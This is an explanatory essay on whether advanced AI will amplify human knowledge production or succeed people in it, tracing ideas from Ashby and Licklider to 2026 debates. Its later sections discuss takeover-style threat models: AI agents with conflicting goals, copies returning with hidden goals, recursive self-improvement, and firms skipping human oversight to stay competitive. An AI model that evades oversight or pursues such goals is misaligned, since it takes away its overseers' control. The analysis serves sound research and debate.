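# Human-AI succession versus amplification: will advanced AI empower people or replace them as the main producers of knowledge?

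## What do amplification and succession mean?

Amplification and succession are two views of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect people's role as the main producers of knowledge. People model and predict the world better than any other animal, and they have long extended that ability with writing, instruments and computers. Those who expect amplification see AI as the next such tool. Those who expect succession think AI systems will take over producing knowledge and leave people to watch or to depend on the results.

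Two imaginary scientists show the difference. An astronomer uses a calculator to work out the orbit of a comet. She chose the comet and the equations, she knows what each multiplication is for, and she can redo any step by hand if a figure looks wrong. A microbiologist uses a computer program to predict which of ten thousand compounds will kill a certain bacterium. The program selects one and a laboratory test confirms the prediction, but neither she nor anyone else can say how the program chose the compound or why it works. Both scientists have learned something, but only the astronomer could explain her result to a student.

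*Amplification* means that AI increases what people can find out, predict and understand, while people remain the ones who know and decide. *Succession* means that AI systems replace people as the main producers of knowledge, whether or not people survive or consent. It would still be succession if people lived comfortably and read the AI systems' findings with interest. Both terms describe what happens, whereas *successionism* is the moral view that such a replacement would be acceptable or good. Someone may expect succession and still reject successionism.

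Amplification requires a person who contributes something. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (An, 2025) illustrates this with proposals to measure augmentation by the ratio of machine work to human work. As the human share shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, so the measure would indicate enormous amplification when the person contributes almost nothing. The paper's evidence about how amplification works in practice is limited, since it comes from informal observation of some 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, but the argument about the ratio doesn't depend on that evidence.

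### Five parts of research

The microbiologist's case is hard to classify under these definitions. She chose the question, and she will decide what to do with the compound. It helps to divide research into five parts and see who did each.

| Part of research | Astronomer with a calculator | Microbiologist with an answer she cannot follow |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | She does | She does |
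| Finding the answer | She does; the machine does the arithmetic | The machine |
| Checking it | She can check every step | She can test the answer, but not the reasoning |
| Understanding it | She does | Nobody |
| Deciding what to do with it | She does | She does |

The division is a rough way to keep track of who did what. The parts overlap in real projects, since people often discover their question only after a few failed answers. But machines can take over some parts without the others. An AI *agent* is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, and it can do all of the finding. A computer can also do the checking when the result is a *formal proof*, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Understanding is harder to delegate, because a person who hands it over no longer has it. Philosophers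 call it *epistemic opacity* when no person can follow all the steps by which a machine or a method reached a result.

Some parts of research matter more than others in deciding whether a case counts as amplification or succession. Amplification requires that people know and decide, so an astronomer who leaves long division to a machine loses very little. She would lose much more if she stopped understanding her results or let the machine choose which comet to study.

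### Three readings of the human lead

People who argue about whether humanity will "keep its lead" in intelligence often mean different things by it. The phrase has at least three readings:

1. Unaided people beat AI.
2. People with tools, AI among them, beat AI working alone.
3. People set the aims and decide, even where AI is more capable.

Two observers could agree on every fact about AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind that predicts how proteins fold, and still reach opposite conclusions because they use different readings. According to an essay on the future of science in the magazine Aeon, people can do this work without computers, but only slowly and at great expense. The essay also repeats DeepMind's claim that the program has saved hundreds of millions of years of research time. So unaided people have lost on speed and cost. Whether people with tools still beat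 the program alone depends on whether a biologist who corrects its output with her own measurements gets better structures than the program does by itself, and the answer may differ from one protein to the next. The biologist still picks the protein and decides what to do with the structure, so people still lead on the reading about aims and decisions.

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a stronger claim than that the person does better with the AI than without it, which is usually true but shows only that the AI is good. If the pair does only as well as the AI alone, the person is adding nothing, however much her own results have improved.

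The readings could also become false for different reasons. Better machines can outperform unaided people, and perhaps people with tools. People could in principle keep control over aims and decisions however much AI advances, but they could also lose it by habitually deferring to a mediocre system. If a hospital's doctors always follow a program's advice, they have given up control over those decisions, whether or not the program is better than they are.

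### Predicting and explaining

To predict is to state correctly what will happen or what a measurement will show, while to explain is to say why, in a way that lets people work out what would change if the circumstances did. Predictions and explanations often come together. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the cyberneticist Ashby (1956) recalls how Leverrier and Adams, puzzled by irregularities in the motion of Uranus, used pencil, paper and mathematics to search for an unknown planet. They found Neptune in a few months, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Their calculation predicted where observers would see the planet and explained why Uranus moved irregularly.

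However, it is possible to predict something without understanding it. A program trained on enough past positions of Uranus might have forecast its irregular path quite well without representing an eighth planet. The forecasts would have been useful, but nobody would have known to look for Neptune. Whether AI amplifies people therefore depends partly on whether they want prediction or understanding from an inquiry, and the earliest writers on the subject wanted different things.

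### Amplifiers and partners, 1956 to 1962

Ashby defined intelligence, for his purposes, as the power of appropriate selection. He declined to inquire into its real nature, writing that "we have problems and we want answers". He argued that the hard part of finding an answer is discarding everything else, because any random process can produce possible answers. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than 100,000 times a second.

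Ashby thought selection could be amplified, just as muscle power could. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace turns the factory's wheels with the coal's energy rather than his own strength. A person can likewise make a small selection that sets off a larger one. Ashby's example is a man who knows two plumbers and decides to telephone one of them, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then does nearly all the selecting by finding that plumber's number in a directory of 50,000, a choice of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000).

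Ashby proposed to do this with social problems. People would state the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Engineers would then connect the economy to a machine that could come to rest only when those conditions held. Until then, the machine would keep disturbing the economy at random. His Homeostat, a working device of four interconnected boxes, did this on a small scale. Whenever its needles drifted from the centre, it tried new settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until the needles were stable again.

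The obvious objection is that the search would take too long. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, a machine that tried every combination would face 100<sup>1000</sup> of them, too many to try at any conceivable speed. If the machine could settle each component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby gave reasons to hope that social problems are closer to the second case, but he had no measurements to show it.

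Ashby's design surprisingly leaves people only one of the five parts of research, choosing the question. The machine finds the answer, checks it against the stated conditions and, because it is coupled to the real economy, puts it into effect. Nobody has to understand the answer. Ashby wrote that once the designer has built the machine and coupled it to its problem, the process runs automatically as far as the designer is concerned. He made "intelligence amplifier" a technical term, but he had in mind something closer to the microbiologist's program than to the astronomer's calculator. His paper does not support the account in *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), which says he saw intelligence as arising from the interaction of people and machines rather than from machine autonomy. *Participatory AI* places him in a tradition of intelligence augmentation that ran beside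 the attempt to build autonomous AI, which it traces to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.

The psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people to be much more involved in the work. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, for example, but saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. He was the only subject, and he said that the sample was inadequate. His remedy was a partnership in which people set goals, frame hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results, while computers run simulations, test models against data and do the clerical work in between. He distinguished this partnership from the "mechanically extended man" of earlier technology, whose tools only lengthened an arm or sharpened an eye, and from "humanly extended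 machines", large automated systems in which the remaining people do whatever the engineers failed to automate.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he preferred to avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. He also qualified his claim that people would set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years". The AI researcher Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads the paper in the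 same way, with augmentation as a possible temporary stage before full automation, but one long enough to deserve thought.

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) came closest to amplification as defined above. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, aimed to raise a person's ability to approach a complex situation, comprehend it and solve its problems, and the improvements he lists begin with faster and better comprehension. In one example, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect thinks to ask about glare, and the computer works out that a certain window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect understands the answer at once and can move the window.

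Engelbart's group at first rejected Ashby's phrase because they hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people more intelligent. They accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belonged to a system made up of a person, language, artifacts, methods and the training to use them. The person in that system may be no cleverer than before. On this view, literate people have been amplified for centuries. But a system can grow more intelligent while the person's share in it shrinks, and Engelbart's framework has no rule for how small that share may become. He had little reason to worry about this in 1962. He wanted comprehension to develop within the individual, but nothing in the design ensures that it will keep pace once the machine produces solutions faster than anyone can understand them.

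### Successors, 1962 to 1993

In the same year the British statistician Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how the partnership would end. He started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a good deal more money would produce one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and only a little more would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Science would develop explosively, people could leave the hardest problems to the machines, and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought it possible but unlikely that machines would instead reach a limit and remain merely very useful for retrieving information.

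Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the idea in the form that has lasted. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the central passage, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The usual word today is *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best people in practically every intellectual task. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Writers now call this process *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent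 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He believed that human survival depended on building it early.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs. Successionism is the view that people should welcome such heirs. Vinge drew on the book for its estimate of when computer hardware would equal the brain. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away.

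Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that superhuman intelligence could come from *intelligence amplification* as well as from AI, which complicates the contrast between amplifying people and replacing them. Amplification would work through networks, closer interfaces, and teams of people and computers. He thought it was very likely the easier route, since it starts from minds that already work. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to see what they could do.

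Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, while a mind built from scratch might not. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans "would become their own successors". Carried far enough, then, amplification in his sense produces beings that overtake ordinary people just as an AI system would, except that these beings would once have been people.

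### Stages or rivals

The late philosopher Paul Humphreys described a similar sequence for science. In his *hybrid scenario*, as the Aeon essay reports it, people and computers share the work of science. In the later *automated scenario*, computers do all of it. They would choose their own questions, gather their own data, and build theories that they judged by their own standards. The essay's example is a model that predicts, to the second, how a particular fallen leaf will decay. Scientists could probably build one with enough money, but they never will because nobody wants it badly enough. A machine with its own research programme might build one.

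Aeon places present-day science at an advanced hybrid stage. Simulations helped physicists know what to look for when searching for the Higgs boson, and AI now does a growing share of the work in several fields, but people still identify the questions and interpret the results. Aeon's classification depends mostly on who directs the work, whereas the ratio that An discusses depends on how much of the work people and machines each do. These criteria can give different answers. Suppose the director of an institute types in one question a year and machines do everything else. She still sets the agenda, so the institute has not reached the automated scenario, but by the ratio there is hardly any human work left to augment. Under the definition of amplification used here, whether this counts as amplification depends on whether anyone at the institute understands the machines' results.

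Licklider and Humphreys both place a period of joint work before science done by machines. On that view, amplification and succession are stages of one process, so evidence that AI greatly helps scientists today is not evidence against succession later. The two views disagree about whether the period of joint work ends. An argues that it need not, because as AI masters routine tasks, amplification moves on to harder ones where expert judgement decides the outcome, and because any process of optimisation still needs someone's values to aim at. Nobody has tested this prediction, and even if it holds, people's role in choosing aims and making judgements is more secure than their role in making discoveries. In Humphreys's automated scenario, machines supply the aims as well.

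The interim could also end at different times for different parts of research. Human mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did calculations for the first American space flights. Less than a decade later, computers did most of that work for the lunar missions, but people still chose the destination.

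## Why might AI remain an amplifier of human thought?

There are reasons to expect that people will keep a part in the thinking, although Licklider and Humphreys both described a future in which machines eventually do it alone. AI might become part of people's minds. People may be able to understand anything a machine can. Institutions may keep control of AI however capable it becomes, and AI may owe whatever intelligence it has to human thought. Each of these ideas has a detailed argument behind it and faces a serious objection.

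### Tools as parts of the mind

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head to see whether it will fit, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers call this an *epistemic action*, an action that changes the world to help someone think. They imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They take it as clear that the implant's work would be part of her thinking. The button does the same work and differs only in being outside her skull.

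Their general rule has become known as the *parity principle*. Applied to AI, it gives this argument:

1. A process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if people would readily count it as thinking had it happened inside the head.
2. Some AI systems carry out such processes in close and reliable connection with a person.
3. So these systems are part of that person's thinking, and what they find out, she finds out.

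Clark and Chalmers extend the principle from processes to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They list four features that make the case clear. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would lack several of these features for most people.

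Clark now expects AI to meet these conditions. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that external information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows, and that people will routinely extend their minds with personalised AI. An assistant that holds someone's notes and letters could be as constant and accessible as Otto's notebook. Automatic acceptance is a harder condition to meet, because a chatbot composes sentences its user has never seen, and some of them are false. If she checks them, she is treating the system like a colleague who might be mistaken. Accepting them unchecked would make the system more like Otto's notebook, but she would have less idea why she believes them.

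An agent poses a further problem because it may adopt goals its user never chose. Clark and Chalmers do not think that having goals prevents a system from being part of someone's mind. They allow that another person can hold some of one's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access. One of their examples is a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, and a waiter has goals of his own. But if he started recommending whatever the kitchen needed to sell, it would be odd to call his suggestions the customer's own beliefs about what she likes, even if she still trusted him and ordered what he suggested. Similarly, an agent might be part of its user's mind while her purposes determine what it looks for and reports, but stop being part of it when other purposes do.

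The person also has to contribute to the work. Clark and Chalmers describe a *coupled system* as a two-way interaction in which every component plays an active part, so that removing the external component makes the whole less competent. By the same test, removing the person should also make the whole less competent. If an AI agent would reach the same result whether or not its user ever checked on it, she is not part of the system.

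A defender can reply that people don't supervise most of their own thinking either. Nobody watches their memory retrieve a name, and Clark and Chalmers point out that many cognitive processes are unconscious. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI's workings are hidden from the user, but it doesn't address AI agents that can work without the user, which a person's memory can't do. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) offers a compromise by placing drawing and writing with generative AI between a person's intentions and the extension of their mind. The risks it considers include alienation and an imbalance of generative power. The roles could also be reversed, with people serving as external resources for a machine's thinking. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* connects this possibility to the design of intelligent systems.

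Some philosophers reject the parity principle. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts Clark and Chalmers's view with the *embedded* view, on which tools support thinking without becoming part of the mind. Nyholm (2023) likewise distinguishes AI that extends people's minds from AI that only enables them to behave in artificially intelligent ways. But whether AI amplifies human thought depends less on where the mind ends than on what the person understands. The microbiologist could count her program as part of her mind and still be unable to explain to a student why the compound kills the bacterium.

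If AI becomes part of people's minds, a company could change what its users believe by updating its model overnight. This would follow from Clark and Chalmers's example of Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. They conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. New Scientist reports that Clark worries about losing the service altogether, for example in a power cut.

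### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained at all. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Ross Dawson, in *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended*, quotes the reply, which comes to this:

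1. Brains and computers are universal, which means that each can carry out any computation the other can, given enough time and memory.
2. So another mind can surpass a human one only in speed and memory.
3. Tools such as pencils and computers supply speed and memory.
4. So people with tools can understand whatever any other mind can.

Computers are universal in the sense that an old laptop with enough storage can run any program that a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Deutsch thinks that anyone who says only superhuman minds could understand some part of the world is saying that the world is not explicable. He compares this to believing in the myth of Persephone.

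But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A clerk with enough time and paper could do all the arithmetic by which the microbiologist's program chose its compound and still know nothing more about bacteria. To understand the choice, he needs an explanation that a person can grasp. Deutsch could answer that people can learn any real explanation piece by piece, and the history of science supports this, since undergraduates now study physics that nobody understood in 1900. Some explanations may still have too many parts for a person to keep track of, even if there is nothing supernatural about them.

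Some explanations might take too long for a person to follow. A scientist who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for fifty years has 360 million seconds to think. At one step per second, an explanation with a billion steps would take her nearly three careers. People usually avoid this problem by finding shorter explanations, as when a law of gravitation replaces tables of planetary positions, and by dividing the work among colleagues and across generations. Nobody knows whether everything worth knowing can be shortened this way.

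Even if people could understand every explanation well within a human lifetime, machines could still find the explanations first. A machine with the same reach as a human researcher, but a thousand times the speed, would do a year's work in under nine hours. People could fully understand any one of its discoveries, but it would make new ones much faster than they could read them. They would then be learning science that machines produce, which is succession even if they learn it very well.

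Deutsch's defenders can say that AI is only another tool, so its speed counts as the speed of the people who use it. This holds for an astronomer's calculator, but much less for a machine that works without her. Dawson, who shares Deutsch's optimism, grants that people may need brain-computer interfaces to keep pace. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand what machines discover, but his argument gives no reason to expect that people will keep making the discoveries.

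### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They don't mean that it is unimportant, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, repeat that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

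1. A new AI method transforms society only after people turn it into products and organisations change how they work.
2. These changes take decades, especially where mistakes are costly.
3. A more capable system does not automatically become more powerful, because people decide what it may do.
4. So people have the time and the means to stay in control, and a growing share of their work will consist of controlling AI.

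There is a fair amount of evidence that AI adoption is slow. In a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

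The distinction between capability and power rests more on argument than on evidence. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor split "intelligence" into these two concepts to rebut the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. For instance, a program might plan better experiments than any chemist and still get no reagents until a laboratory agrees to order them. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, identifies this distinction as the heart of the dispute. People who fear superintelligence expect greater capability to bring greater power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent this.

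Slow adoption protects jobs better than it protects the human lead in discovery. A mathematical proof adds to knowledge as soon as someone has checked it, without any hospital or factory having to reorganise first. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this point by arguing that AI will need to experiment on people and organisations to go beyond existing scientific knowledge, in anything from drug testing to economic policy. They add that societies will not let such experiments multiply rapidly. Their argument is convincing for medicine and social science but has little force in mathematics or programming, where a computer can test a million attempts without harming anyone.

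Critics also doubt that people will hold on to power. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares the coming change in cognitive work to earlier changes in mechanical work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that when machines replaced muscles, people moved on to work with their brains, and that it is unclear what they would move on to next. dkalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to overcome many obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people are free to set limits, but institutions can also give power away, as the hospital does when its doctors approve whatever the program advises.

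Events in 2026 challenged this position, and its defenders responded several times. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2026), that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention. They added that without the code or the logs, nobody could tell how much the agents had copied from public examples. But they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

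The same month, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. They acknowledged that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI company that uses its own models for research seems to be in a similar position, because it has few outside institutions to wait for. Good expected machines to begin overtaking people in AI research.

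In July, Narayanan gave a keynote at a machine learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. This is more cautious than the original essay, which argued that AI's impact would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

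By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, with human and organisational change as the main bottleneck (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They also saw a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Their evidence is that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. These results are early, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with better models. Lambert similarly thinks AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, which would make good ideas more valuable (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026).

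In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026) of the AI company Anthropic draws the opposite lesson from the same year. He writes that AI has begun to operate at the frontier of human science, "sometimes autonomously", and that the singularity is in its early stages. He and Narayanan could both be right about 2026 if the autonomous results come mainly from fields where answers are easy to check. They disagree about whether the other fields will follow, and a few rejected papers are too little evidence to settle that.

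### Intelligence derived from people

A final argument is that human writing already contains a great deal of human understanding before any AI model learns from it. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, by a product manager at the company and a professor at Linköping University, bases this on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of experience. People see a cup as the same cup while they walk around it, and they recognise a melody even though each note fades. Words such as "round" and "larger than" express these stable features.

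1. Language models learn from writing in which people have already recorded their understanding of the world.
2. The models can extend the patterns in that writing, but they have no experience of the world with which to correct them or to form new concepts.
3. So their intelligence derives from human intelligence and extends it, and it is a mistake to see them as rivals.

Microsoft uses this to explain why models make fluent but false statements, and why they handle familiar patterns of reasoning well but fail when combining concepts in new ways. It calls the second failing a structural boundary, not simply an engineering limitation. This claim is bold because the success of a better model could disprove it.

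Learning from people doesn't by itself stop a system from surpassing them. A student who learns physics from her teachers' books may later discover something none of them knew. In Microsoft's account, the difference is that the student can test her ideas against the world, while a language model has only text. But AI systems can learn from more than text. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it needed little more than a description of the game and enough computing power, and that within hours it could play better than any person.

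In this method, called *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something, a rule scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In chess the rules determine who won, so a program can improve without human games or human judgments. Developers now train language models in a similar way on programming tasks and mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. These models first learn from human writing, but training then rewards a correct answer even if no person has ever written it down. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the boundary that Microsoft describes.

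Someone who accepts all this can still say that AlphaZero's skill derives from people, who invented chess and decided that checkmate would count as winning. People also choose which theorems are worth proving and write the software that checks the proofs. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that AI only extends what people already understand. People would supply the questions and the standards while machines supplied the answers, which is close to the arrangement Ashby proposed in 1956.

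The method also works only where someone can write a rule that scores the results easily. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of trial and correction, but this took more than two decades because errors on the road are so dangerous. No rule can score a theory about the causes of a war, and the effects of a new drug become clear only after patients have taken it. In fields like these, AI still depends heavily on people's observations and their judgement of what counts as a good answer.

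## Why might AI displace people as the main producers of knowledge?

AI might displace people because it becomes better at research than they are, or because companies, universities and governments gradually stop needing them. People who expect this disagree about whether it would be good, but their reasons for expecting it don't depend on that. Some argue from the advantage humans have over other animals, and others from what employers do when a machine can do the same work for less.

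### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the *gorilla problem* and asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar case in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). (AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) His *second species argument* is that people would become the second most intelligent species on Earth and could lose control of their future, as gorillas did. Ngo adds two conditions to the comparison. The machines would have to be agents with large-scale goals, and those goals would have to conflict with people's.

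Both arguments depend on the idea that people dominate gorillas because they are more intelligent, which is only partly true. In his 2025 interview with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people learned to hunt seals in the Arctic. Hunters have to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat. No one could work out all the steps alone, so each generation copied its elders and improved a little on what they did. If human power comes largely from shared knowledge and cooperation, a machine more intelligent than any one person might still be weaker than millions of people with libraries and laboratories. But AI systems learn from the same libraries, and they can also work together in large numbers.

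The most intelligent people often aren't the most powerful. Physicists built the first nuclear weapons, but politicians decided when to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor mean this kind of separation when they distinguish capability from power. Russell or Ngo could answer that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between people and gorillas. However, people choose how to train AI and what to let it do, while gorillas had no say in how humans developed. The history of humans overtaking other species can't show how much difference that choice will make.

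Machines could make nearly all new discoveries while people still owned the machines, chose their projects and could switch them off. So the doubtful claim that intelligence leads to power matters more to Russell's and Ngo's worry about control than to the future of science.

### Copying, speed and shared memory

A university that wants a hundred microbiologists as good as its best one would need many years to find and train them. If an AI system were as good as that microbiologist, the university could run a hundred copies as soon as it had enough computers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists other advantages of AI systems: they can work without tiring, and developers can retrain or update them much faster than people acquire new skills.

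The number of copies depends on the supply of computing power. In *We Won’t be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the economy's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. On these figures, all the computers together equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and an estimate for 2007 was a thousand times lower. If capacity kept growing a thousandfold every 16 years, it would match the brains of eight billion people between about 2049 and 2060. It would surpass the brains of the much smaller number of researchers long before that. These figures compare only hardware, and computers would also need suitable software to make discoveries.

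A hundred copies of one expert are also less useful than a hundred different experts, because they share her blind spots. Sutton suggests that an AI system with spare computing power could make its copies differ by sending one to study something new, then merging what it learned into the original's memory. People can share their findings only by explaining them, which is slow and leaves a lot out. But Sutton isn't sure that merging would work. The copy might have changed too much to fit back in, or it might return with a virus or hidden goals that altered the original. To guard against this, the system would have to check what each copy brought back, which would use up some of the time saved.

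### The human bottleneck

Even very fast machines would speed up research only modestly if people still had to do part of the work. Suppose a person must spend 20 days of a 100-day project choosing the question and checking the results. If machines did the other 80 days' work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it would go only five times as fast.

If people do a share *f* of the work and machines do the rest *s* times faster than before, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). As *s* grows, this approaches 1/*f*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

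| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if machines do the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if machines do the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |
| None | 10 | No limit |

The formula assumes that people's tasks take as long as before and that nobody can do them while the machines are working. Under those assumptions, people remain essential and AI amplifies them up to a limit.

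But faster machines also give laboratories more reason to remove people. Suppose a 100-day project includes ten days of human checking and 80 days of work done by machines that are no faster than people. Skipping the checks shortens the project to 90 days. If the machines worked instantly, the project would take 20 days, and skipping the checks would shorten it to ten, doubling the laboratory's speed. Its competitors would then have to skip the checks too or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to become uncompetitive for this reason.

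Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking answers will become the main bottleneck. Producing answers gets cheaper as computers improve, but checking them takes human time, which does not get cheaper. They expect companies to use more and more unchecked work, because each company keeps the gain while everyone shares the risk. They also doubt that AI can safely do the checking, since it may have the same blind spots as the system that produced the answer. They therefore call the present arrangement unstable, in which people approve what machines do. Their argument rests on an economic model, and they think heavy investment in checking could prevent the worst outcomes.

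Competition doesn't always favour removing people. A drug company that skips its safety checks might reach the market first and then go bankrupt from lawsuits. The pressure to remove people is strongest where results are easy to check or mistakes do little harm, as in mathematics.

### What economists expect experts to do

Restrepo asks what would happen in the long run if AI could do every kind of work. He assumes that machines can replace any human skill, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more and more of it, or its value rises without limit. He calls other work *supplementary* because the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples of bottlenecks include energy production and science. He suggests that hospitality, literature and academic economics may be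 supplementary.

He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people designed experiments while machines did everything else. The machines' output would keep growing but the supply of experimental designs would not, so each new design would become more valuable. Eventually it would become worthwhile to use computing power to design experiments too.

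In Restrepo's model of science, the level of technology comes to depend on the sum λ*Q* + *H*. *Q* is total computing power, λ is the fraction of it devoted to science, and *H* is the work of human scientists, measured by the computing power needed to replace them. People's share of the research is therefore *H* / (λ*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 1 and λ*Q* is 9, people do a tenth of the research. If computing power then grows a hundredfold while the number of scientists stays the same, people's share falls to about 0.1 per cent. The scientists could all keep their jobs and discover as much as ever, but machines would produce nearly all the new knowledge.

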